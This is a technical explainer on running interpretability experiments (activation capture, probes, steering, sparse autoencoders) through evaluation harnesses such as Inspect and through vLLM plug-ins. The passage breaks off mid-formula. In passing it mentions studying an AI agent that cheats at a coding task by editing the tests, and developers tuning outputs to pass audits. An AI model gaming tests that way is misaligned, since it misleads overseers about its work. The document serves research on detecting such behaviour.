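# Whether Black-Box Evaluation Harnesses Can Host Interpretability Experiments

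## What a harness passes to a model, and what interpretability needs

An evaluation harness is software that runs a set of tasks on an AI model, scores the outputs and records the run. Researchers use harnesses to measure how well language models answer exam questions, write code or carry out long jobs with tools. Two widely used open harnesses are Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced AI systems), and lm-evaluation-harness, from the research group EleutherAI. Their developers designed both for models that take in and return text. This kind of evaluation is called black-box because the evaluator uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

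Interpretability studies what happens inside a model between input and output. Its experiments are white-box, meaning they use the model's internal states or its weights, the numbers set by training. Many experiments also change those states or weights. A researcher may want to learn from one run both whether a model cheats at a coding task and what happens inside it while it cheats. The harness must then carry more than text.

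### One call through Inspect

An evaluation in the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is a task with three parts. A dataset supplies samples, each usually a prompt and a target answer. A solver produces the model's answer, either with a single call or with an agent that uses tools over many turns. A scorer grades the answer by comparing text, using another model, or applying a custom rule. The Institute and its partner Meridian Labs provide more than 200 ready-made evaluations in this form.

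One sample, from an earlier welcome page of the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, tests whether a model can keep track of what people know. Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The model must say where Hannah will look for the sweater, and the target answer is "pantry".

Inspect puts this question into a message list, which it keeps in an object called the TaskState. The UK AI Security Institute's *Solvers* gives the code for the simplest solver, a single line that passes the TaskState to a generate function. That function calls the model provider, the component that connects Inspect to a particular API, library or inference engine (software that runs a model quickly for many requests at once). According to the institute's *Model APIs*, the provider converts messages, tools and settings into the model's native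 format, sends them, and puts the reply into an object called ModelOutput. Inspect then appends the reply to the messages, stores the ModelOutput in the TaskState and passes the TaskState to the scorer.

The table lists what crosses the interface, following the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.model*, the reference for these objects.

| Direction | What crosses | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| To the model | Messages | System, user, assistant and tool messages; text, images, audio, documents |
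| To the model | Tools | Descriptions of functions the model may call, and a preference among them |
| To the model | Sampling settings | Temperature, maximum tokens, random seed, stop sequences and others |
| From the model | Text | One or more answers, each with the reason generation stopped |
| From the model | Tool calls | Function name and arguments |
| From the model | Token counts | Input, output, cached and reasoning tokens, sometimes a price |
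| From some models | Log-probabilities | How likely the model made each token |

None of this depends on how the model works inside, so a researcher can switch between Inspect's more than 20 providers by changing a name on the command line. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on how much access auditors of AI systems need, lists this independence among the strengths of black-box testing. It also says the results necessarily reflect how the system would behave in practice, which is true for the inputs the auditor tried.

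A black-box test can miss problems that would show up only on inputs nobody tried. In the sweater story, "pantry" is also the last place the text mentions, so a model that repeats the last place scores as well as one that works out what Hannah knows. More stories would help separate the two, but only if the evaluator thinks of the right ones. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that a system can pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased, and that a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs on just the cases it covers.

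### Inside the forward pass

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. One run of this computation is called a forward pass. To write an answer, the model runs a forward pass, picks a token from the prediction, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The model first turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, uses 4,096 numbers per token. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, 32 in this model, and each layer adds something to it. If x is the vector for one token on its way into a layer, then

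x′ = x + attention(x, earlier tokens)
x″ = x′ + mlp(x′)

where the attention step brings in information from earlier tokens and the MLP, a small network, processes each token on its own. (Both steps also rescale their input, which the formulas leave out.) This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so whatever a layer passes on to later layers passes through it. At the end the model multiplies the last vector by one more matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Any vector or tensor that the model computes on the way is an activation.

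Researchers access activations with hooks. A hook is code that runs at a chosen point in the forward pass, such as after layer 16, and receives the activation there. It can capture the activation, which means copying it and letting the pass continue unchanged, or replace it with a different vector. Inspect also uses the word "hook" for code that runs when an evaluation run, a sample or a model call starts or ends (UK AI Security Institute, *Hooks*). None of these hooks runs inside the forward pass.

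A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from activations. To find out whether a model keeps track of who saw the sweater move, the researcher writes many such stories, captures the vector at the last token of each, and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

is close to 1 when the absent person knows of the move and close to 0 otherwise. If the probe does well on stories it was not fitted to, the information is present in the activation. The model may still make no use of it.

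Steering can help show whether a model uses information in its activations. A researcher adds a steering vector, v, to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Researchers commonly compute v by taking the average activation over stories in which Noah knows and subtracting the average over stories in which he does not. During generation, a hook replaces the activation x with x + αv, where α sets the strength. If the model's answer then has Noah going to the pantry instead of the bucket, v affects the answer. A large α can make the text incoherent, so the researcher has to check that the rest of the answer still makes sense.

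Both methods require the researcher to pick the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the activations instead. It is a network that rewrites an activation as a few active features from a large learned dictionary:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)  x̂ = Df + c

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, f has many more entries than x, and the columns of D are the dictionary. Training pushes x̂ towards x and, with a penalty, pushes most entries of f to zero. A researcher then looks at the texts that switch a feature on and guesses what it stands for. With an activation oracle, the researcher instead asks a question in plain language. The oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations injected into it. Researchers capture a vector from the subject model (the model under study), insert it into the oracle's forward pass, and ask, for example, whether Noah knows where the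 sweater is. The oracle replies in text, and the reply can be wrong.

### Five kinds of access

Casper and colleagues sort access into black-box, grey-box (some limited internal information) and white-box (weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune the model). These classes are too coarse for planning an experiment. Their definition of grey-box access can include neuron activations, yet their table of techniques lists all of mechanistic interpretability as unavailable to a grey-box auditor, because the example of grey-box access used there is sampling probabilities. Dividing access into five kinds separates the experiments better, since each kind requires something different from the software.

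1. *Reading activations.* The researcher captures the residual stream at the end of each sweater story and trains a probe on it. A copy that arrives after the call is enough.
2. *Changing activations.* The researcher adds a steering vector after layer 16 at every token and compares the answers with and without it. The change has to be in place before the pass, but the researcher can settle it in advance.
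3. *Deciding on a change within the same forward pass.* A hook runs the probe at layer 12, and only if the result exceeds 0.9 does another hook add the steering vector at layer 20. The researcher's code has to run between the two layers. If the harness hands over activations when the call is finished, the model has already picked its tokens.
4. *Computing gradients.* The researcher takes the score of "pantry" minus the score of "bucket" and computes how this difference would respond to a small change in each activation. The result estimates which tokens and layers the answer hung on. It takes a backward pass, a second computation that runs from the output back through the layers.
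5. *Reading or editing weights.* The researcher takes a unit vector v and replaces each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with (I − vvᵀ)W, so that none of these matrices can write along v any more. The edit affects every later request, not just one call. Fine-tuning also belongs here, and Casper and colleagues value it as a way to find harmful capabilities that lie dormant.

Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can do all of this in a Python script without a harness. Inside a harness, the same person has only the access that the provider and the engine behind it pass on. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" access for cases where users can run arbitrary processes on a system indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. According to their table, this access allows every technique on this list except taking the weights away.

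### Log-probabilities and the limit set by closed APIs

Log-probabilities show more about the model than text does, but less than activations. The model turns its final score z for each vocabulary token into a probability, p = exp(z) / Σ exp(z), and the log-probability is the logarithm of p. In the sweater story, the text shows only that the model answered "pantry", while the log-probabilities can show whether it gave that word a probability of 99 per cent or 51 per cent. They can therefore reveal a steering effect too weak to change the word. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* therefore treats access to log-probabilities as separate from both black-box access and access to the weights.

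Harness developers have long supported log-probabilities because ordinary benchmarks need them. Hugging Face's *Lighteval documentation*, for another open harness, lists them as a requirement for its likelihood and perplexity metrics (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a given text). The UK AI Security Institute's *Model Providers* shows how Inspect gets them from the inference engine vLLM. The solver requests a single new token along with the log-probabilities of the prompt, so a call meant for generating text can measure how well the model predicts existing text.

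Log-probabilities show only the end of the computation. Inspect returns them for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, while current models have vocabularies of a hundred thousand tokens or more. With the full set of scores and the last weight matrix, a researcher could recover the final residual-stream vector, but would learn nothing about earlier layers and could not change the computation. Log-probabilities provide none of the five kinds of access.

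Even log-probabilities are not available from every provider. The Institute's list of providers that return them includes OpenAI, Grok, Together AI and four ways of running open models, but not Anthropic. The company behind a closed model runs it on its own servers and decides what the API accepts and returns, and Inspect's developers have to adapt to those decisions. Their Anthropic provider no longer sends a temperature, because Anthropic's API rejects the setting as of its 21 October 2026 version, and OpenAI's reasoning text reaches Inspect in encrypted form by default.

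When a company runs a closed model, the activations exist only briefly in the memory of its machines. If the server does not include them in its reply, provider code on the researcher's side cannot recover them. Replay, which means running a finished transcript through the model again, would require the weights. A researcher can run the transcript through an open model instead, but this produces only the open model's activations. White-box work in a public harness is therefore limited to models whose weights the researcher holds, unless a developer opens its own servers to such work.

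### Two openings in Inspect

For open models, Inspect's call can carry white-box data in two places. The extra_body setting takes a free-form dictionary and adds it to the request. The Institute documents this setting for OpenAI, vLLM and SGLang, another inference engine. The metadata field of ModelOutput holds a free-form dictionary in the reply. An ordinary OpenAI call already uses both when a researcher labels a request "baseline" through extra_body, OpenAI's server echoes the label, and Inspect places it in the metadata.

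The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) records that the metadata field was added in version 0.3.45, on 11 November 2024, together with some fields for Groq, a company that hosts open models. The field was not added for interpretability, and the Perplexity provider uses it to store web search results. But because it is a dictionary, it can also hold a list of vectors, and Inspect's local providers use it to return hidden states (Inspect's term for activations). On the request side, *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference* describes vLLM-Lens, an add-on that takes its instructions for each call from extra_body.

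The rest of Inspect does not prevent interpretability experiments. The UK AI Security Institute's *Custom Scorers* describes a scorer as a Python function that receives the whole TaskState, so it can run a probe on the metadata as easily as it can search the text for "pantry". One of Inspect's hooks runs just before each model call and can change the settings, so a researcher could use it to add a request for activations to a finished evaluation without rewriting it. However, the TaskState holds only the latest ModelOutput, so in a long agent run, a scorer that needs activations from an earlier turn has to get them from somewhere else.

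The two openings suit some kinds of access better than others. To read activations, a researcher can name the layers in extra_body and get the vectors back in the metadata. To change activations, the researcher can send a steering vector in extra_body. Deciding on a change within the same pass is harder, because it takes a hook, which is code, and a request to a server travels as JSON, a text format for numbers, strings and lists. Either the engine already has the rule built in and the request supplies its threshold, or someone has to package the code as text and the server has to be configured to run it. Gradients raise the same problem, because the request would have to define the quantity to differentiate, and they also need an engine that can run a backward pass. Weight edits can bypass the call, because the researcher can edit the model first and then point Inspect at the new files.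 With vLLM, the researcher only has to append the name of a LoRA adapter, a small add-on that modifies the weights, to the name of the model.

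## Reading activations through Inspect's local providers

Inspect has seven providers for models that run on the researcher's own hardware. As of November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute documents access to activations for three of them: Hugging Face, nnterp and TransformerLens. The first two put activations into the metadata of ModelOutput. TransformerLens takes a model that the researcher has already attached hooks to. None of the three uses extra_body for this. The researcher sets up access when loading the model, and the setting applies to every call.

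### The hidden_states option

The Hugging Face provider runs open models with transformers, a Python library from the company Hugging Face. One extra argument on the command line turns activations on:

`inspect eval sweater.py --model hf/meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct -M hidden_states=true`

During generation, the transformers library stores activations as tensors, which are multidimensional arrays of numbers. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* gives the shape of such a tensor as batch size × sequence length × hidden size. The batch is the group of prompts the model processes together, and the hidden size is the length of each token's vector. A JSON log cannot hold tensors, so the provider converts each sample's activations into nested lists, which a scorer reads as `hidden_states[step][layer]`.

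A step is one forward pass. In the first step the model processes the whole prompt, so each layer's entry holds one vector per prompt token. In every later step the model processes only the token it has just written, so each layer's entry holds a single vector. Suppose the sweater prompt has 80 tokens and the answer has five:

- hidden_states[0][16] holds 80 vectors. The last one belongs to the last prompt token, where the sweater probe reads.
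- hidden_states[1][16] holds the vector for the first token of the answer.
- hidden_states[4][16] holds the vector for the fourth token of the answer.

The fifth token has no vector because generation stops before the model processes it. If a probe needs that vector, the researcher has to generate one more token.

The model has 32 layers, but the layer index runs from 0 to 32 because index 0 holds the vectors from before the first layer. Index 16 holds the output of the sixteenth layer. In Llama models, the vectors at index 32 have also gone through the model's final rescaling step, so a probe fitted there is trained on rescaled vectors rather than the plain residual stream.

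Prompts in a batch must be the same length, so the software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones, usually at the front. The institute does not document whether the provider removes the vectors for these tokens, so counting from the end of the list is safer than counting from the start.

Activation results from Inspect versions before 0.3.263, released on 3 September 2026, may be unreliable. According to the UK AI Security Institute's changelog, the Hugging Face and nnterp providers in those versions silently logged hidden states as None. When running batches, the Hugging Face provider also attached the whole batch's activations to each sample, so a scorer that always took the first row would have probed the same sample up to 32 times. Since the fix, solvers and scorers receive nested lists instead of tensors, so older analysis code may need to convert them back to tensors.

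The institute fixed a second fault on 6 October 2026, in version 0.3.277. Before that, concurrent Hugging Face requests for different models or settings could all run with the model and settings of the first request. Anyone who compared a model with a weight-edited copy in the same run may have received both sets of answers from one model, which would make the edit appear to have no effect.

### How much there is to store

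Take a sample with about 1,200 tokens of prompt and answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the option returns

33 layer outputs × 4,096 values × 1,200 tokens ≈ 162 million numbers.

At 2 bytes each, this is 324 MB. As JSON text, one sample takes about 2.4 GB, assuming 15 characters per number. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the number closest to 0.1 is 0.10009765625, which takes 13 characters. Smaller values often take more, and each number also needs a comma and sometimes a minus sign.

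| What the researcher keeps | Numbers | At 2 bytes each | As JSON text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 33 layer outputs, all 1,200 tokens | 162 million | 324 MB | 2.4 GB |
| One layer, all tokens | 4.9 million | 9.8 MB | 74 MB |
| All layer outputs, one token | 135,000 | 270 KB | 2 MB |
| One layer, one token | 4,096 | 8 KB | 61 KB |

The sweater probe needs only the last row. Saving that row for 1,000 stories takes 61 MB of text, while saving everything takes 2.4 TB. Compression shrinks the log file, but Inspect still has to build the full text first. Memory runs out even sooner, because a number in a standard Python list takes about 32 bytes, so the nested lists for a single sample occupy around 5 GB.

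The hidden_states option is either on or off, with no documented way to choose layers or tokens. A solver can keep one vector after the call and delete the rest from the metadata, but the provider has already built the full lists by then. Inspect also logs each model call as a separate event, and that event may keep its own copy.

Inspect's own hooks, which run outside the forward pass, do not solve this either. The hook that runs before each model call cannot change `hidden_states`, because it is a model argument, not a per-call setting. Another hook receives the complete sample when it ends and could copy the activations to a separate file, but the UK AI Security Institute tells users not to modify the sample there, so the full lists stay in the log. Inspect also turns most errors in these hooks into warnings, so a run can finish normally after failing to save its activations.

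The cleanest solution is a custom provider. The UK AI Security Institute describes a provider as a Python class that receives the model arguments when it loads and returns a ModelOutput from its generate method. A researcher can write one that takes a layer number as an argument and cuts the tensor down before converting it. This takes a modest amount of code, but the researcher has to maintain it as Inspect changes.

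In agent runs, the volume of activations grows faster than the transcript. Each model call includes the conversation so far, and its first generation step returns activations for all of it. If an agent takes 20 turns and each adds 1,000 tokens, the calls return vectors for 210,000 token positions, although the transcript has 20,000 tokens. At 2 bytes per number, those vectors take up 57 GB, compared with 5.4 GB for the transcript's 20,000 tokens alone.

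Because of this repetition, the first step of the last call also covers the earlier turns. A scorer can therefore read their activations from the latest ModelOutput, the only one the TaskState keeps. This requires the model's chat template to pass on the full text of those turns, and some templates drop a model's earlier reasoning.

### Batching and agents

A graphics processor (GPU) can process 32 short prompts together much faster than one after another. The Hugging Face provider therefore collects calls into batches of up to max_connections, which is 32 by default. If two seconds pass without a new call, it runs the calls it has collected so far.

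The institute advises users to tune max_connections by hand so that batches fit into GPU memory. Activations make this harder because the transformers library keeps them in memory until generation ends. With 32 samples of 1,200 tokens, the activations take 10.4 GB on top of about 16 GB for the weights of Llama 3.1 8B.

Exam questions suit this kind of batching. All the prompts are ready at the start and the answers have similar lengths. Agents need it to work differently:

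- *Answers differ in length.* One agent writes a 40-token command while another writes 2,000 tokens of code. Both replies come back when the longer one is complete, so the first agent cannot run its command until then.
- *Calls arrive at different times.* One agent's tool finishes in a second and another's takes five minutes. The provider then runs small batches and leaves much of the GPU idle.
- *The wait repeats at every turn.* An agent working alone spends two seconds waiting for others to join its batch. Over 50 turns, this adds 100 seconds.

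Setting max_connections to 1 should remove the wait, but it also prevents batching. The vLLM provider batches automatically and is generally much faster, so researchers commonly generated transcripts with vLLM and then switched to transformers for the white-box part. The post *vLLM-Lens* calls this workflow slow and inflexible.

### The nnterp provider

nnterp is a library for running the same interpretability code on different models. It builds on nnsight, which lets a researcher's code read and change activations during the forward pass. The layers of GPT-2 are at model.transformer.h and those of Llama at model.model.layers, so code written for one fails on the other. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, describes how the library gives them common names, so that layers_output[5] works on more than 50 model variants.

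Inspect's nnterp provider has the same hidden_states option as the Hugging Face provider, also off by default. The institute describes the [step][layer] layout only for Hugging Face, so a researcher should check the shape of the lists before fitting a probe. Layer numbers can also cause mistakes, because the output of the sixteenth layer is layers_output[15] in nnterp's own code but is at index 16 in the Hugging Face lists.

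One reason to choose nnterp is that when it loads a model, it checks whether layer outputs have the expected shape and whether changing an activation changes the output. Dumas reports that transformers 4.54 altered what Llama and Qwen layers return, which caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. nnterp's checks caught the change on the first day. Dumas describes them as sanity checks that do not guarantee correctness.

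With nnterp alone, changing activations takes a few lines of code. The example in nnterp's documentation runs the model on the word "Hello" inside a block of code that replaces the output of layer 10 with the output of layer 5. In Inspect, the provider starts the run itself, so the researcher has nowhere to write this block. The institute documents four arguments for the provider, none of which specifies an intervention. They set when to load the model, which devices and number format to use, and whether to return hidden states.

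The provider forwards any other argument to the function that creates the nnterp model. That function runs once, before the first prompt, so it has no obvious place for a per-call instruction such as "add this vector at layer 16". It accepts enable_attention_probs=True, which makes nnterp expose how strongly each token attends to each earlier one, but the institute documents no metadata field for these values. As documented, Inspect can return hidden states from nnterp but cannot pass nnterp's interventions to the model.

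### The TransformerLens provider

TransformerLens is a library for studying how language models compute their answers. It can store any internal activation and run functions, called hooks, that edit, remove or replace activations as the model runs. Inspect's provider for it reverses the order used by the other providers, so the researcher first loads a HookedTransformer, the library's model class, in Python and attaches the hooks. The researcher then passes this model to Inspect as the argument `tl_model`, along with generation settings such as temperature and maximum length.

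This order makes steering possible. A hook after layer 16 can add αv to the residual stream, and Inspect runs the sweater stories on the steered model as it would on any other. The hooks are ordinary Python functions, so one can store a probe's result and another can act on it at a later layer in the same pass. Since the evaluation runs in the same Python program, a solver can change α before each call.

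The institute documents no hidden_states option here, so the hooks must also save any activations the researcher wants. A hook can write them to a list, and the solver can copy them into the sample's record after the call. If several samples run at once, the hook cannot identify which sample it is processing, and two solvers can overwrite each other's α. Running one sample at a time avoids both problems but is slower.

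The provider has two documented limitations. It does not support tool calling, so it cannot run an agent that cheats at a coding task by editing the tests. The researcher would have to generate the agent's transcript with another provider and replay it in TransformerLens. The provider also needs its model as a loaded Python object, which cannot be passed on the command line.

The model name is free text and doesn't affect which model runs, so a log could name a plain Llama model when every answer came from a steered one. Including the steering layer and strength in the name, as in transformer_lens/llama-8b-layer16-alpha4, is a simple precaution.

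Inspect's documentation still covers only HookedTransformer, but version 3 of TransformerLens deprecates the usual function for loading that class in favor of a new class, TransformerBridge. By default, the two classes produce different activations because HookedTransformer adjusts the weights on loading.

### What each route allows

The table compares the three providers on the five kinds of access, using only documented features.

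| Access | Hugging Face | nnterp | TransformerLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading activations | Yes, in the metadata | Yes, in the metadata | Yes, if the researcher's hooks save them |
| Changing activations | No option | No option | Yes |
| Deciding on a change within the same pass | No option | No option | Yes |
| Computing gradients | No option | No option | Not in Inspect's call, but possible on the same model object |
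| Reading or editing weights | Load an edited model from a folder | Load an edited model from Hugging Face | Edit the object before passing it on |

None of the three calls returns gradients, because generation normally runs without saving the records that a backward pass needs, and those records cannot be recovered from lists of numbers. With TransformerLens, the researcher still has the model object in the same program, so a scorer can run the finished transcript through it again and compute the gradient of "pantry" minus "bucket".

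The Hugging Face column leaves out two workarounds. In one, a researcher finds the model object and attaches hooks to it, which is possible because the provider loads the model in the same Python program as the evaluation. The institute does not document this workaround, and an update could break it.

The other workaround uses a documented feature. Some models on Hugging Face come with their own Python code, which Inspect runs if the user sets `trust_remote_code=true`. A researcher could publish a version of Llama whose code adds the steering vector at layer 16, either always or only when the output of a built-in probe exceeds a threshold. Inspect would run this like any other model. Inspect leaves the setting off by default because such code can do anything on the machine that runs the evaluation.

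These providers are sufficient for single-turn tests on a model that fits on one or two GPUs. A researcher can collect activations with the Hugging Face provider and run the steering experiment in TransformerLens. They are poorly suited to long agent runs, because the Hugging Face provider batches them poorly and TransformerLens cannot call tools. The vLLM provider is the natural choice for those runs, but the institute documents no option for it to return or change activations. vLLM itself has been able to extract hidden states since version 0.18.0, according to Schmitt-Ulms's *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, though its developers built the feature mainly to help train small models that speed up large ones.

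## Why fast inference engines hide internal states, and how plug-ins recover them

Reading or changing activations in vLLM is hard mostly because the engine gives up, for speed, four conditions that make hooks work in an ordinary Python script. In such a script, the tensor a hook receives belongs to one known prompt, Python runs during every forward pass, every intermediate result is briefly in memory, and the whole model is on one device.

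### Four optimisations and what each one blocks

Unlike Inspect's Hugging Face provider, vLLM puts together a new batch before every forward pass, which is called continuous batching. One batch may process an 80-token prompt for one request and generate one token for each of 31 others. The engine stacks all 111 tokens in a single tensor with one row per token. *ORIGAMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) gives the tensor's shape as number of tokens × vector length, so nothing in it marks where one request ends and the next begins. A hook that adds a steering vector to the whole tensor steers all 32 requests, which ruins a comparison between steered and unsteered sweater stories on the same server. To steer only some of them, the hook needs a map from rows to requests. According to *vLLM-Lens*, vLLM keeps such a map for its own use, and the vLLM-Lens add-on reads it to find each request's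 tokens.

CUDA graphs prevent Python hooks from running during inference. A GPU runs a forward pass as a series of small programs called kernels, which the CPU normally launches one by one. When each pass produces only a few tokens, launching the kernels can take longer than running them. vLLM therefore runs a dummy pass at startup, records its kernels as a CUDA graph, and replays that graph from then on. A Python hook runs during the recording but not during replay, so it can't capture activations for a probe or decide when to steer. Each batch size needs its own graph. *Breaking the Ice* (2026), a study of vLLM's startup, reports that recording graphs for Llama 2 7B takes 0.33 seconds for three batch sizes and 1.8 seconds for 60.

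One way around this is to run vLLM in eager mode, which skips the graphs and launches every kernel from Python. Hooks work again, but generation is slower. The other way is to write the capture or steering step as a GPU operation and install it before the graph is recorded. The operation becomes part of the graph and runs at every replay, but always with the same tensor shapes and memory addresses.

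For each token, an attention head computes a score for every earlier token, which determines how much information it takes from that token. Storing the scores of all 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B for a text of 1,200 tokens would take almost 3 GB, and the amount grows with the square of the length. FlashAttention avoids this by computing the same output in small blocks inside the GPU chip and discarding each block's scores after use. A researcher therefore can't read the scores to check whether the model attended to "Noah leaves" before it answered "bucket", though probes on the residual stream still work.

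Large models do not fit on one GPU, so tensor parallelism splits each layer's matrices across several. Each GPU computes some of the attention heads and part of the MLP, and the GPUs then add up their partial results. A hook on one GPU therefore misses the heads on the others. It also matters exactly where a steering vector is added, because if four GPUs each add it to their partial result, the sum contains it four times.

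White-box work is still possible when a model is split across GPUs. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, ran models of up to 70 billion parameters on four GPUs with DeepSpeed, a library for splitting models this way. While the model generates text, wrappers around its layers save the newest token's vector and can add a steering vector in the same pass. Afterwards, a logit lens multiplies the saved vectors by the model's final matrix to show the most likely next word at each layer. Saving one vector per layer for each of 1,500 tokens takes 1.97 GB with the 70B model.

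On Llama 3.1 8B, Desai and colleagues' method generated 20 to 25 tokens per second, against 0.6 for an earlier logit-lens tool, a speedup of up to 41 times. The comparison somewhat favors the method, because they re-implemented the earlier tool and it reruns the model for each layer. The speeds for larger models need confirmation, because their table's caption still has a note to replace dummy values with measured results. The system also handles only one text at a time, so it does not solve the mixed-batch problem.

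### vLLM's own extraction

vLLM's built-in extraction solves the batching problem by borrowing from another feature. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass. Some draft models take the large model's hidden states as input, so vLLM already had code to hand these over. Schmitt-Ulms describes how the developers added a dummy draft model that only stores what it receives. It puts the hidden states in its own KV cache, the memory in which an engine keeps results for earlier tokens, and a connector then writes them to disk. The engine tracks this cache by request like any other, and the method also works with tensor parallelism on a single machine.

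In version 0.18.0, the feature saved the hidden states of prompt tokens only, which is enough for a probe at the end of the sweater story but not for studying what happens while the model answers. The current edition of vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* documents a request option, `include_output_tokens`, that adds the hidden states of generated tokens to the file. It is off by default, so a researcher who forgets it gets a valid file without the answer's hidden states. An earlier edition lists no per-request options, and comparisons from that time still describe the feature as limited to prompts.

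The server's reply contains the path of a file that holds the vectors and token IDs. Schmitt-Ulms explains that the hidden states can be too large for the body of a reply. For 8,000 tokens and four layers of Qwen3-8B, for example, they come to 268 MB.

Three details can spoil an experiment:

- The operator chooses the layers when starting the server, so a request cannot ask for a different one.
- The last layer's output comes without the model's final rescaling, unlike in the Hugging Face lists, so a probe fitted to one does not fit the other.
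- vLLM's documentation tells users to switch off chunked prefill, which splits long prompts over several passes. The earlier examples did this explicitly. The current ones no longer do, although the warning is still there, and the safe course is to set the option by hand.

The feature can read the vectors passed between layers, but it can't read other internal values or change any of them. Researchers need a plug-in to read individual attention heads or values inside the MLP, or to steer the model.

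### vLLM Hook

vLLM Hook, a plug-in from IBM Research, separates the work inside the engine from the analysis. A worker captures or changes activations during the forward pass, and an analyzer processes the captured values afterwards. A configuration file specifies which layers, heads and token positions both should use. The current version has three workers: one for hidden states, one for attention queries and keys, and one for steering.

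One of IBM's examples checks for prompt injection, in which a document contains text meant to give the model new instructions. The configuration file lists 41 attention heads of an 8-billion-parameter Granite model. FlashAttention never stores the attention scores for these heads, but their queries and keys exist as ordinary tensors. The worker therefore saves the query q of the last token and the keys k of the tokens before it, and the analyzer recomputes the scores as softmax(q·k/√d), where d is the number of entries in q. If the scores for the original instruction are low, the analyzer flags the prompt.

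Measurements of how much version 0 slows inference disagree sharply. *vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026) reports 1.072 seconds for a run with this detector and 1.060 without it, a difference of 1 per cent. Steering a small Phi-3 model took about 2.7 seconds, roughly the same as vLLM without steering, while the Hugging Face version took 25. But *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found the plug-in unusable even at one request per second. The wait for the first token rose from 12–34 milliseconds to 152–252, and later tokens took five to eight times as long.

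The tests differ in how much data they save. Ko and Chen read selected heads, whereas Yu and colleagues copied the hidden states of every layer to the CPU, and version 0 stopped the computation for each copy. Both teams also ran their tests in support of their own software. Ko and Chen's result is the better guide for a probe at one layer, and Yu and colleagues' result is the better guide for a full record of an agent run.

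Version 1 changes the part that caused most of the delay. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes workers that reserve fixed memory for each layer and, by default, build their capture or steering step into the CUDA graphs. Python hooks remain an option in eager mode. The paper claims "only a small decoding overhead" but gives no figures, and the version 0 measurements don't show how fast version 1 is.

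IBM's *vLLM.hook*, the plug-in's project page, also compares the plug-in with vLLM's own extraction. When extracting states for all tokens, the two return equivalent numbers, but the plug-in leaves more GPU memory free because it needs no dummy draft model. When the plug-in saves only the last token's states, extraction time does not grow with the length of the prompt, which suits the sweater probe.

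### DMI

Yu and colleagues built DMI to record as many internal states as possible without slowing the model. The researcher inserts a small HookPoint module anywhere in the model's code. When the forward pass reaches it, a kernel copies the tensor to a reserved buffer on the GPU, and the forward pass continues. A separate thread moves the copies to the CPU, attaches the request and token numbers, and writes them to a database. Because the copying is a GPU operation, vLLM can capture it in the CUDA graph.

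A HookPoint can read queries, keys, values, MLP inputs and outputs, the residual stream at several places in a layer, and the final scores. It cannot read attention scores unless the user disables FlashAttention. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* reports that on Qwen3-4B, HookPoints make about 438 captures per forward pass, compared with 37 hidden-state tensors from vLLM's own feature, and collect 13 times as much data per token.

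DMI slowed generation by 0.4 to 6.8 per cent across three models with seven HookPoints per layer in the Hugging Face library. Ordinary PyTorch hooks at the same places slowed it by 34 to 60 per cent, and nnsight slowed it by 54 to 71 per cent. On vLLM, DMI increased the time per token by less than 10 per cent at up to 16 requests a second.

These figures hold only while the link between GPU and CPU can carry the data. The layer outputs of Llama 3.1 8B come to 270 KB per token, so a server that reads 50,000 prompt tokens a second produces 13.5 GB a second. Recording thirteen times as much would produce about 176 GB a second, nearly three times what the fastest PCIe link on an H100 server can carry. When Yu and colleagues enabled 325 HookPoints, including attention scores without FlashAttention, processing prompts took about seven to eight times as long as normal. DMI can limit the slowdown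 by dropping some requests from the record, which reduced the extra time in one test from 692 per cent to 56 per cent. In an evaluation, this would leave some samples without activations, and those samples would not be a random selection because one built-in rule drops the newest requests first.

HookPoints copy tensors without changing them, so DMI extends only the first of the five kinds of access, reading. However, HookPoints on queries and keys slightly changed Qwen3-0.6B's output in bfloat16, because they kept the compiler from merging neighbouring operations. HookPoints in most other places left the output bit-for-bit identical.

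### What interpretability methods ask of an engine

Blum, Silberstein and David started from the methods rather than the engine. They surveyed 20 published methods and described each by four properties: whether it reads or writes activations, under what condition it acts, where inside a layer it acts, and in which layers. Their three primitives are a read, a write, and a conditional write, which changes an activation only if a condition is met.

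The survey assigns each of its 20 methods to one of ten representatives. Eight methods write unconditionally, five write on a condition, and seven read. Four of the seven that read need attention scores, so only two probes and a sparse autoencoder could work from returned hidden states alone. The survey covers a small, hand-picked set of methods, but it suggests that a harness that only returns activations would miss most of the methods in this literature.

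The ORIGAMI system builds all three primitives into vLLM. The researcher writes a short program that specifies the primitive, the condition, the layers and the place within each layer. Before the server starts, a compiler turns the program into kernels at those places, and vLLM records them in its CUDA graphs together with the model. ORIGAMI comes with 15 ready-made kernels, and users can add their own.

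### A decision between layer 12 and layer 15

The paper's main example makes a model refuse certain requests and answer all others normally. It needs a condition vector c, which marks the kind of request to refuse, and a refusal vector r. Let h₁₂ be a token's vector after the MLP in layer 12. The program computes

s = (h₁₂ · c) / (|h₁₂| |c|)
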